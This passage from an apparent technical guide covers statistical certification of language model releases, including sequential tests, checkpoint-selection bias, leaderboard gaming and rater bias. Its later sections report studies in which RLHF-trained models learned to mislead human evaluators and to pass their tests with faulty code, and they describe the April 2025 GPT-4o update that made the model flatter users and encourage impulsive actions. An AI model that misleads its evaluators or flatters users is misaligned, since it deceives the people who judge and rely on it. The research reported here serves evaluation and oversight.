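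The construction is useful when predictions are easy to produce in large numbers and the test has to run for a long time. Csillag and colleagues used it to monitor a deployed classifier with labels for about 0.5% of its inputs, and it detected a growing error rate much sooner than a test using the same labels alone. When they substituted predictions for the missing labels, the alarm went off before the error rate had passed its limit.

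### When to fix the sample size instead

A fixed sample is better if the developer will buy all the labels anyway. Suppose the true rate is 76% and the budget is 400 labels. The exact binomial test passes the model about 84% of the time. The betting test with a bet of 0.286 uses about 260 labels on average but passes the model about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a test on a fixed sample of 260 would. Early stopping therefore saves few labels when the developer already has a good idea of the true rate. It helps when the rate might be anywhere from 72% to 90%, or when the developer can keep buying labels after an unclear result.

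A fixed sample can also be more practical, for example when an outside firm returns all the labels in one batch or a release date leaves no time to collect more. If the labels come in a few large batches, the developer can run a fixed-sample test after each batch at a stricter error level. This may lose less power than a test that allows stopping after every label.

Early stopping also makes the observed acceptance rate misleading. With a bet of 0.286, the wealth reaches 20 after $n$ labels when the observed rate is about $0.731+9.8/n$. A model that passes after 100 labels therefore has an observed rate of about 83%, whatever its true rate is. The certificate that the true rate exceeds 70% is still valid, but a developer who also wants to publish the acceptance rate should use a fixed sample or report the confidence sequence alongside it.

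## Certifying a model chosen from several

So far, every certificate has covered one model that the developer froze before collecting labels. A training run usually leaves many checkpoints, and the developer wants to release the best one. Suppose there are 20, people would accept exactly 75% of the responses from each, and raters label 400 responses per checkpoint, all to different prompts. Each observed acceptance rate then has a standard error of 2.2 points. The largest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed rate is on average about 79%, 4 points above the true rate.

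Each of the 20 averages is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces bias. The checkpoints here are equally good, so whichever ranks first does so by luck. If one checkpoint were several standard errors better than the rest, it would rank first anyway and the bias would almost disappear.

A model with a true rate of 70% has a 4.4% chance of reaching the exact binomial pass mark of 296 acceptances. If all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 70%, the chance that at least one reaches it is 59%, so a developer who applied the usual formula to the winner would wrongly certify it 59% of the time.

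### When the checkpoints share prompts

Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide each candidate's measurement error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. Only the second part affects which checkpoint wins. If labels for two checkpoints on the same prompt have correlation $c$, the winner's bias is about

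$$1.87\,\sqrt{1-c}\times\text{standard error}.$$

The two models we compared earlier on the same 400 prompts had a correlation of 0.63. With that correlation, the bias from choosing the best of the 20 checkpoints falls from 4 points to about 2.5. The error that the checkpoints share adds no bias, but it is still part of the winner's score, and comparing the checkpoints cannot reveal it.

### Three remedies and their cost

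The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint and then label a fresh sample of its responses. If the developer has already bought 8,000 labels to compare 20 checkpoints, 400 more add 5% to the cost. The earlier labels are used only to choose the model, so all the bounds for a single model apply unchanged. A developer who can afford only 400 human labels can use the proxy reward or a separate judge to choose the checkpoint, then use all 400 labels to test it. The certificate is valid even if the chosen checkpoint is a poor one. If it fails and the developer tests the runner-up, the two tests have to share the 5% error level.

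The developer can also keep the original labels and use a union bound. The chance that at least one of $m$ bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. If each bound has an error level of $\delta/m$, all of them hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, including the one for the winner. Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

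| Candidates | Margin with 400 labels each | Labels per candidate for a margin of 0.061 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 400 |
| 20 | 0.087 | 800 |
| 400 | 0.106 | 1,200 |
| 8,000 | 0.122 | 1,600 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by 20 adds only 400 labels per candidate, because the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The exact binomial bound is tighter, but its margin widens by a larger proportion. For 300 acceptances out of 400, the bound falls from 0.712 to about 0.685, and recovering the original margin would take almost three times as many labels per checkpoint. The pass mark rises from 296 to 306 acceptances, so the model in the running example would fail if the developer had used its labels to pick it from 20 candidates.

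Still, the union bound can be the better choice once the labels exist. If all 20 checkpoints have a true rate of 75% and are tested on separate prompts, luck raises the winner's score to 79%, which gives a bound of about 0.73, compared with 0.712 from a typical fresh sample. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.63, the two methods give about the same bound. If one checkpoint is clearly the best, luck adds little to its score, and the fresh sample gives the higher bound.

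The $\log m$ term is the simplest complexity term in learning theory. A model specified in $k$ bits is one of at most $2^k$ candidates, so choosing it adds at most $k\log 2$ under the square root. The developer may also divide the error level unequally among the candidates. If candidate $i$ gets a share $p_i$, its margin contains $\log(1/p_i)$ instead of $\log m$. Giving half to the final checkpoint, which the developer expects to choose, reduces that checkpoint's margin to 0.068 and raises the others' margins to 0.091. The shares act like the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, and $\log(1/p_i)$ is the KL divergence from that prior to a posterior that puts all its weight on candidate $i$.

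The union bound is more conservative than necessary when candidates share prompts, because their errors tend to occur together. A multiple-comparison method can estimate the correlations and calculate how large the largest of the 20 errors is likely to be. Under the normal approximation, a one-sided bound for a single model subtracts 1.645 standard errors, and the union bound for 20 models subtracts 2.81. With a correlation of 0.63, subtracting about 2.55 is enough, which reduces the labels needed by about a sixth. Arawjo's evalstats package makes a similar adjustment when it compares several models, and it puts models it cannot distinguish in the same band.

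### Reusing labels as training continues

A union bound over a list of candidate models requires that the list not depend on the labels. Developers often test a model, change the training in response to the result, and test again. If every round uses fresh prompts and labels, dividing $\delta$ among the rounds still works, because each model is fixed before its labels are collected. But rounds sometimes share labels, for example when a program compares each new model's answers with the same human-written reference answers. The later models then depend on the labels used to evaluate them.

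Hu and Tang measured the result in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

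*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the damage from reusing labels depends on how much the developer learns about them. If the results reported so far fit into $k$ bits, they can lead to at most $2^k$ different next models, and a union bound can cover them all. Suppose a developer runs ten rounds on the same 400 labels and sees only "pass" or "fail" after each. At most 1,023 models could arise, and the Hoeffding margin is 11 points. If the developer sees the exact number of acceptances each time, the margin is 27 points. If the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, only ten models are possible, one for each number of earlier failures, so the margin is 8 points.

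Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits this leakage automatically. The developer has one labelled set to use freely and a second, the holdout, that only the program can access. For each question, such as a model's average score, the program works as follows:

1. It compares the average on the open set with the average on the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the average on the open set. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
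3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout barely changes the probability of any set of answers. Models built from those answers therefore cannot depend much on the quirks of that sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ adaptively chosen questions is within $\tau$ of the true value while the budget lasts, if the size of the holdout is of order

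$$\frac{\log(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\log\big(\log(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\} .$$

The number of questions can thus grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

In the Thresholdout experiment, a program built classifiers from 10,000 examples with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. When the program also used an ordinary holdout of 10,000 examples to select variables, accuracy on that holdout exceeded 63%. With Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared, but the experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 20 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. A developer with a few hundred labels can more realistically collect fresh labels or strictly limit what each test reveals.

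### Selection in public rankings

Public rankings of chat models face the same problem. Chatbot Arena rates models from users' votes between anonymous pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many variants privately and published only the ones they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the ranking.

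*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that publishing the best of several scores inflates ratings, but its estimates of the effect are inconsistent. The summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the paper's simulation drew scores with an arbitrary spread. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each inflated the best rating by about 11 points. The accompanying *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

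A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the highest rating among 50 equally good models would be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. For a certificate, only this error due to luck matters, because a variant that is truly better remains better after release. Singh and colleagues' fairness objection does not depend on luck, however, because a company with more attempts is more likely to find a strong variant.

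The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

Arena, as the site is now called, still allows several private variants under its April 2026 policy, but it marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. This is the fresh-sample remedy if the final rating uses only the new votes. If the rating also includes the old ones, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

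Rankings without private testing have a winner's bias too. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks, ranking the models again on that set, and measuring how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

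When half of the tasks were used to rank the models and the other half to check the winners, the correction reduced the average error for the top-ranked model from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction requires no extra labels, but it removes only the average bias, so a certificate must still include a margin for the remaining error.

### Ranking models with votes and a judge

A developer choosing among models can use fewer votes by comparing the strongest candidates more often. This makes the sample uneven, and earlier votes influence which pairs people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* introduces PP-Rank, which weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of selecting that pair. PP-Rank also uses prediction-powered inference to add a judge's predictions on many other prompts, and it can weight the judge differently for each pair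 of models.

PP-Rank then calculates intervals for all pairwise rating differences together, using the distribution of the largest error among them. If the whole interval for a pair is above zero, PP-Rank certifies that the first model beats the second. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models certified to beat it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it is certified to beat. The certified rankings are all correct at once with approximately the stated probability, so choosing the winner needs no further correction.

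The researchers tested this on ten language models, with a reward model in place of human voters. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts with only judge predictions. Using only votes on random pairs, they certified the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating the votes on uncertain candidates raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. The inverse weights were essential. When sampling favoured the top five models, there was at least one pair for which nominal 90% intervals from ordinary PPI++ missed the true rating difference in every trial. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true difference at least 88% of the time for every pair.

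The guarantee holds for large samples at an evaluation time fixed in advance, provided every pair always has at least some minimum probability of being chosen for human comparison. It covers only relative quality, so the release rule in the running example would need a separate certificate.

### A stream of updates

A company that releases updates every week makes many decisions, and at a 5% error level a few bad updates will eventually pass. Dividing the error level among all the updates makes each test stricter as their number grows. For ten updates, each betting test must reach a wealth of 200 instead of 20. For a model with a true rate of 76% and the earlier bet of 0.286, this raises the average number of labels from about 335 to 600.

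False discovery control is less strict. The false discovery rate is the expected share of certificates that are wrong, counting the share as zero when there are none. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the wealth of a betting test when labelling stops is an e-value, so a developer can feed it directly into procedures that control this rate. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced one for a batch of tests, the e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (e-BH). With $m$ updates, the developer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

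$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{m}{k\,\delta},$$

and certifies the top $k$ updates. With ten updates and $\delta=0.05$, a single certificate requires an e-value of 200, but five require only 40 each and ten require 20 each.

If the procedure issues $R$ certificates, each wrong one has an e-value $e$ of at least $m/(R\delta)$, so its share of the certificates, $1/R$, is at most $\delta e/m$. At most $m$ updates are undeserving, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of wrong certificates is at most $\delta$. Expectations add even when the tests depend on one another, so the updates may share prompts. But each e-value must be valid on its own, and it may not be if the developer trained the update in response to the labels that test it.

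When updates arrive one at a time, the developer cannot wait for the whole batch. The e-LOND procedure, from *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023), certifies update $t$ if its e-value is at least

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\gamma_t\,(D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the number of certificates issued so far and the $\gamma_t$ are positive numbers, chosen in advance, that add up to 1. With $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, the tenth update needs an e-value of 2,200 if none of the first nine passed, but about 314 if six did. The false discovery rate stays below $\delta$ at every point in the stream, again under any dependence.

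These procedures give only a weak guarantee about any particular release. If every update in a batch is bad, e-BH issues a certificate at most 5% of the time, but any certificate it issues is wrong. Both procedures require an e-value of at least 20 at the 5% level, so each bad update has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes can be much higher. With 50 excellent updates and 50 bad ones, e-BH might set the threshold at an e-value of 40, and the chance that at least one bad update passes could exceed 70%. The developer may accept that risk for changes that are easy to reverse, but should otherwise divide the error level among the releases.

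## What the human labels measure

Every bound so far has treated the human label as correct. But some raters are stricter than others, and all of them may miss the same kind of error. More labels reduce some of these problems and leave others untouched. To see which, let $X_{ij}$ be rater $j$'s label for response $i$, and split it into parts:

$$X_{ij}=v_i+b_i+a_j+e_{ij}.$$

The intended value $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets the standard the developer had in mind, and 0 if not. The shared bias $b_i$ is the average label that the whole population of raters would give the response, minus $v_i$. The leniency $a_j$ is how much more often than average rater $j$ accepts responses. The noise $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as lapses of attention and one rater's peculiar reaction to one response. Leniency and noise average zero over the population of raters, so the gold reward is

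$$G=V+B,$$

where $V$ is the average intended value and $B$ the average shared bias. A certificate is about $G$. The developer usually cares about $V$.

Suppose $R$ raters each label $m$ different responses, which the developer assigns to them at random. If $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of leniency, the variance of the observed acceptance rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat G)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R}+\frac{G(1-G)-\sigma_a^2}{Rm}.$$

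More labels shrink the last term, but only more raters shrink the first. $B$ does not appear in the formula, so adding labels or raters does not reduce it.

### Five raters or forty

Suppose leniency in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.08, so that a fairly lenient rater accepts 83% of responses and a fairly strict one accepts 67%. The precision of the result then depends heavily on how many raters provided the labels.

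| Raters × labels each | Standard error | Lower bound (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 80 | 0.042 | 0.682 |
| 5 × 8,000 | 0.036 | 0.691 |
| 40 × 10 | 0.025 | 0.709 |
| 400 × 1 | 0.022 | 0.714 |

The certificate fails with five raters, and would still fail with a hundred times as many labels from the same five, but it passes with forty raters. The formula we used for repeated prompts gives an effective sample size of about 108 independent labels for 400 labels from five raters, and about 306 for 400 labels from forty.

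The developer can see the problem in the data. If the five raters accepted 68, 66, 60, 55 and 51 of their 80 responses, the standard error calculated from their five acceptance rates is 0.040. Five rates are also too few to estimate the spread well, so the usual multiplier of 1.645 rises to 2.13 and the bound drops to about 0.66.

A developer who overlooks this and applies the exact binomial pass mark of 296 will issue too many false certificates. With five raters, a model that the rater population accepts 70% of the time would pass about 18% of the time, instead of 4.4%. The exact bound of 0.712 is still valid for a narrower claim about what these five people would accept, but few release rules concern only five particular people.

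A standard deviation of 0.08 is plausible. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066. With 80 labels per rater, that would reduce 400 labels to the equivalent of about 139 independent ones. The running example would also fail with five such physicians, at 0.690.

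In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked at the same problem in comparisons between models. They asked how many ratings a test needs to distinguish a faithful copy of human ratings from a copy with 30% of the responses randomly changed. In one dataset, people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches and 2,500 when they accounted for them.

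They advise evaluators to collect more ratings for each item, which suits their purpose of comparing models with the whole spread of human opinion. For estimating an acceptance rate, a new rater's label on a new response is more useful than a second label on a response that has already been rated. When the claim compares two models, having the same rater judge both models' responses also helps, because the rater's leniency then largely cancels out.

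Additional raters have to come from the population the claim is about. Forty people from one contractor, trained by one supervisor on one set of examples, may all be lenient in the same way, and any such shared tendency is part of $B$.

### How often careful people disagree

Expert raters often disagree on open-ended tasks. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared physicians' scores on five kinds of clinical reasoning. Physicians agreed on 95% of responses about managing a patient, but on only 67% for a set of diagnostic cases scored with a 19-point guide. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation agreed on 71% of comparisons, although each took over an hour to grade on average.

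The physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had two raters. Their agreement is weaker than this suggests because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Better models may make agreement even harder. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) measured how similarly clinicians ranked outputs, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Median agreement was between 0.47 and 0.57 in the first four experiments and between 0.38 and 0.43 in the last three. By then, the clinical notes had improved and the notes' scores had bunched near the top.

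Disagreement among raters doesn't widen the certificate's margin if each response goes to a different, randomly chosen rater, because the variance $G(1-G)$ already includes every reason why one label might be 1 and another 0. Disagreement matters because it makes it less clear what the average label measures.

### Slips, values and readings of the rubric

Two raters may disagree about a response because one of them made a mistake, because they hold different values, or because they understand the rubric differently. More careful rating would remove the mistake but would not settle a difference in values. Different readings of the rubric are a fault in the instructions.

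Slips can be detected by asking the same person to rate the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas could not do this because no physician in HealthBench saw a case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-read borderline samples agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. If people's ratings of language model responses are anything like that, much of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent from one occasion to the next.

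HealthBench suggests that physicians have more trouble grading answers to vague prompts than answers to questions medicine hasn't settled. A separate panel of physicians had marked each prompt by its kind of uncertainty. Where medicine had no clear answer, raters disagreed on 13.4% of cases, practically the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, they disagreed on 28.0%.

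Real users will keep sending vague prompts, so the developer can't drop them from the sample. The developer can, however, specify in the rubric what makes a good response to a vague prompt, including whether a clarifying question is acceptable. This would help only a little, since the marks explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A forced choice hides some of these differences. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater may find more than one verdict reasonable. Suppose the developer asks the raters in the running example to tick every verdict they could defend. They tick only "accept" for 240 responses, only "reject" for 60, and both for the other 100. When they had to choose one verdict, they accepted 60 of those 100, which brought the total accepted to 300.

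So 60% of the responses are clearly acceptable and 85% are at least defensible. The 75% in between depends on how raters break ties. Telling them to reject when in doubt would have lowered the count to 240, far below the pass mark, with no change in the model or in anyone's opinion of it. Yet 300 acceptances could also have come from raters who had no doubts. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the list of options covers every combination. Adding a third option, "either verdict is reasonable", is enough to distinguish them.

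Across 11 rating tasks and 9 models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method of choosing a judge, by its agreement with forced-choice labels, sometimes selected one that performed 31% worse than the judge they would otherwise have picked. They add that prediction-powered inference uses the same labels. It corrects a judge toward the human verdicts, including any flaws in them.

### What averages and majority votes hide

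Very different models can have the same 75% acceptance rate. Raters might all accept the same three-quarters of a model's responses, or each response might be acceptable to 75% of raters.

Many evaluators collect several labels per response and keep the majority verdict. This makes no difference to the first model. For the second, a response gets a majority of three with probability

$$0.75^3+3\times0.75^2\times0.25\approx0.84,$$

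and a majority of five with probability 0.90. With a very large panel, the acceptance rate approaches 100%. The developer could pass almost any threshold by enlarging the panel, so the written claim has to state whether it concerns one randomly chosen rater or a majority of a given size.

Majority votes are especially misleading when groups of raters disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of the raters belong to a group that accepts 90% of the responses, and the other 30% belong to a group that accepts 40%. The average is again 75%. A majority vote of a large panel would almost always match the larger group's judgment, and even the plain average doesn't show that the smaller group rejects most of the model's responses.

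Researchers have built datasets to expose such splits, and Pandita and colleagues use two of them, DICES and D3code. For DICES, a diverse set of 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. For D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of 4,554 items. Both datasets keep every individual rating with an identifier for the rater. A developer with 400 labels can at least do the same, and can record each rater's group if the release rule is meant to protect more than one group.

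A claim that both groups accept more than 70% needs a separate test for each group. Each test can use the full 5% error level, because if the claim is false, at least one group is at or below 70%, and that group would have to pass its own test by chance. Testing both groups requires more labels, since a group whose true rate is 75% needs about 500 of its own for an 80% chance of passing, as many as the whole study needed before.

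### Errors that raters share

Disagreement at least leaves traces in the data. Suppose instead that the raters agree perfectly, and that all of them accept the same 20% of bad responses because the errors in them are hard to spot. They reject no good ones. With a false approval rate $f$, the gold reward is

$$G=V+f(1-V),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{G-f}{1-f}.$$

An observed 75% then corresponds to an intended value of $0.55/0.80=68.75\%$, which is below the threshold. More labels from these raters would make the developer more confident in a model that should not pass. With 40,000 labels, the lower bound would rise to about 0.746. High agreement between raters would not be reassuring either, because these raters already agree completely and the error remains.

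Majority votes help only if raters miss different bad responses. If each rater independently misses 20% of bad responses, a majority vote of three raters misses about 10% and a vote of five misses about 6%. If they all miss the same ones, a vote of any size still misses 20%.

Very little shared bias is enough to invalidate the running example's result. With the exact binomial bound of 0.712 in place of $G$, a false approval rate of 4% lowers $V$ to 0.70.

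Raters who follow their instructions perfectly can also share a bias if the rubric is too generous. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens of each of 50 difficult medical cases, which normally run to about 1,600 tokens, and had a model trained on physicians' scores grade its answers. GPT-5 solved 12% of the cases when only its first choice counted, and 42% when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten. The researchers suspect that such rubrics reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning.

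### Training that raises false approval

Training can raise the false approval rate, for the same reason that it made judges overlook more bad responses. The developer therefore can't measure the rate once and rely on that measurement to correct for it after further training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this with real people. It used models with 7 billion parameters and two tasks with known answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test it was given, 34 on average.

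For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people check code by writing a few simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged the models' responses to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and earned more when they were right.

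Correctness hardly changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points. The researchers measured false approval on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Setup | False approval before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The error rate rose for 71% of the evaluators in the first setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so most of the change belongs in $B$ rather than in individual gullibility, $a_j$. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's faulty programs tended to be harder to read, and they tended to pass the tests that people thought of. One passed every test its evaluator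 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the correct answers and had people judge their answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false approval increased much less. The larger increase in false approval therefore came from training on a reward that faulty answers could earn, not from training in general.

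The programming figures show why relying on an old estimate of $f$ is dangerous for the developer. If raters reject no good responses, an acceptance rate of 75% implies an intended value of 64% using the false approval rate from before training, but only 52% using the rate from after training.

#### How far the result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious flaws in the question-answering setup. The program had cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88% of examples the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models were never given the passages. Because the model usually could not work out the right answer and was not rewarded for giving it, it could only learn to sound right.

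Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they put the flaws back but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation and tested only this setup.

A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that many training programs cut long inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

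The critics make a strong case against the question-answering figures, which we should not read as the effect of normal training. But people did approve more of the wrong answers, and raters who can't check a source are fairly common. The critics' case against the programming result is weaker. About a third of the programming prompts were cut off, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but the critics themselves would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect. Still, that result comes from ten evaluators and one small model, so developers can't apply its figures to their own models.

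Other work suggests the same, though it did not measure false approval. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), fine-tuning with RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured. On political topics, for instance, vague "weasel words" became 9.8% more frequent, and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became 4.1% more frequent.

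### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

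Before release, the standard test sets gave generally good results, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the other results, and it chose to release the model.

A larger trial would not have helped, since users did like the responses. The trial measured the gold reward of a procedure in which users give the labels, and that reward differed from the intended value. A few experts had noticed the difference, but the process had no way to turn their doubts into a number that could stop the release. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such doubts even when user trials look good.

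Thumbs-up ratings from users are much rougher than the labels in the running example, where raters follow a rubric and have no personal stake in the answer. Chandna and colleagues also stress this difference. The episode shows that this kind of bias can get through a professional review, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a false approval rate, so it doesn't show how large the bias was.

### Measuring the bias and allowing for it

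#### Expert review

The most direct remedy is to have experts relabel a random subset of the sample. In prediction-powered inference, the ordinary raters then take the place of the biased judge, and the experts supply the correction. Suppose experts review 100 of the 400 responses without seeing the first verdict, and overturn 6 acceptances and no rejections. The estimate falls to $0.75-0.06=0.69$, with a standard error of about 0.031. Using only the 100 expert labels would give a standard error of 0.046, so including the ordinary labels makes the estimate more precise.

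This is a good way to detect a problem. If the false approval rate is 20%, about one response in 16 is a wrongful acceptance, and the chance that 100 reviews turn up none is under 0.2%. It is less useful for passing a strict test. The simplest strict method is for the experts to review all 300 acceptances and none of the rejections. The number of acceptances they confirm cannot exceed the number of good responses, so the exact binomial pass mark of 296 still applies. The model therefore passes only if the experts overturn at most 4 of the 300, and at a false approval rate of 20% they would overturn about 25.

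At an hour per response, this review would take 300 hours. The experts' labels also define a new gold reward with its own bias. The experts agree with each other 71% of the time, so their labels can't be treated as ground truth. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who inspect responses themselves can also be misled.

#### Tasks with checkable answers

Some prompts have answers that a program or a reference solution can check. The developer can have the fine-tuned model answer these prompts and mix the wrong responses, unmarked, into the raters' work. The share of these that raters accept estimates $f$. The wrong responses must come from the fine-tuned model because $f$, like a judge's error rates, does not carry over from the reference model.

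The weak point is the assumption that raters are as accurate on prompts whose answers can't be checked as on those whose answers can. Raters who catch a faulty program by running it may have no comparable way to catch bad advice. The estimate of rater error would then be too low on the uncheckable prompts, where it matters most.

#### More time or help

Raters with more time should miss fewer errors, but the same budget then buys fewer labels. Say the developer can pay for 20 hours, and that going from 3 minutes per response to 12 cuts false approval from 20% to 5%. If the true value is 68.75%, the slower raters would overstate it by 1.6 points instead of 6.3. The standard error would grow from 2.2 points to 4.6, because there would be 100 labels instead of 400. The slower raters would give the better estimate, but 100 labels can rarely certify a model whose true value is close to the threshold.

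It is unclear whether extra time cuts false approval that much. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent more effort on the programs that fooled them. Models can also help raters by breaking a task into steps, writing tests, criticising a response or debating its merits. Wen and colleagues say that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. An assistant that shares the fine-tuned model's blind spots might even make raters more confident in a wrong verdict.

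#### An explicit allowance

Whatever bias remains, the developer can put it in the certificate. If the gold reward is at least $L$ and the false approval rate is at most $f$, the intended value is at least $(L-f)/(1-f)$. This holds even if raters also reject some good responses, which would only make the true value higher. For the running example, with $L=0.712$:

| Largest false approval rate allowed for | Intended value is at least |
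|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 |
| 4% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 48% (programming after training, in Wen and colleagues) | 0.45 |

To certify an intended value above 70% with an allowance of 20%, the developer would need to certify a gold reward above 76%, which requires 319 acceptances out of 400 instead of 296.

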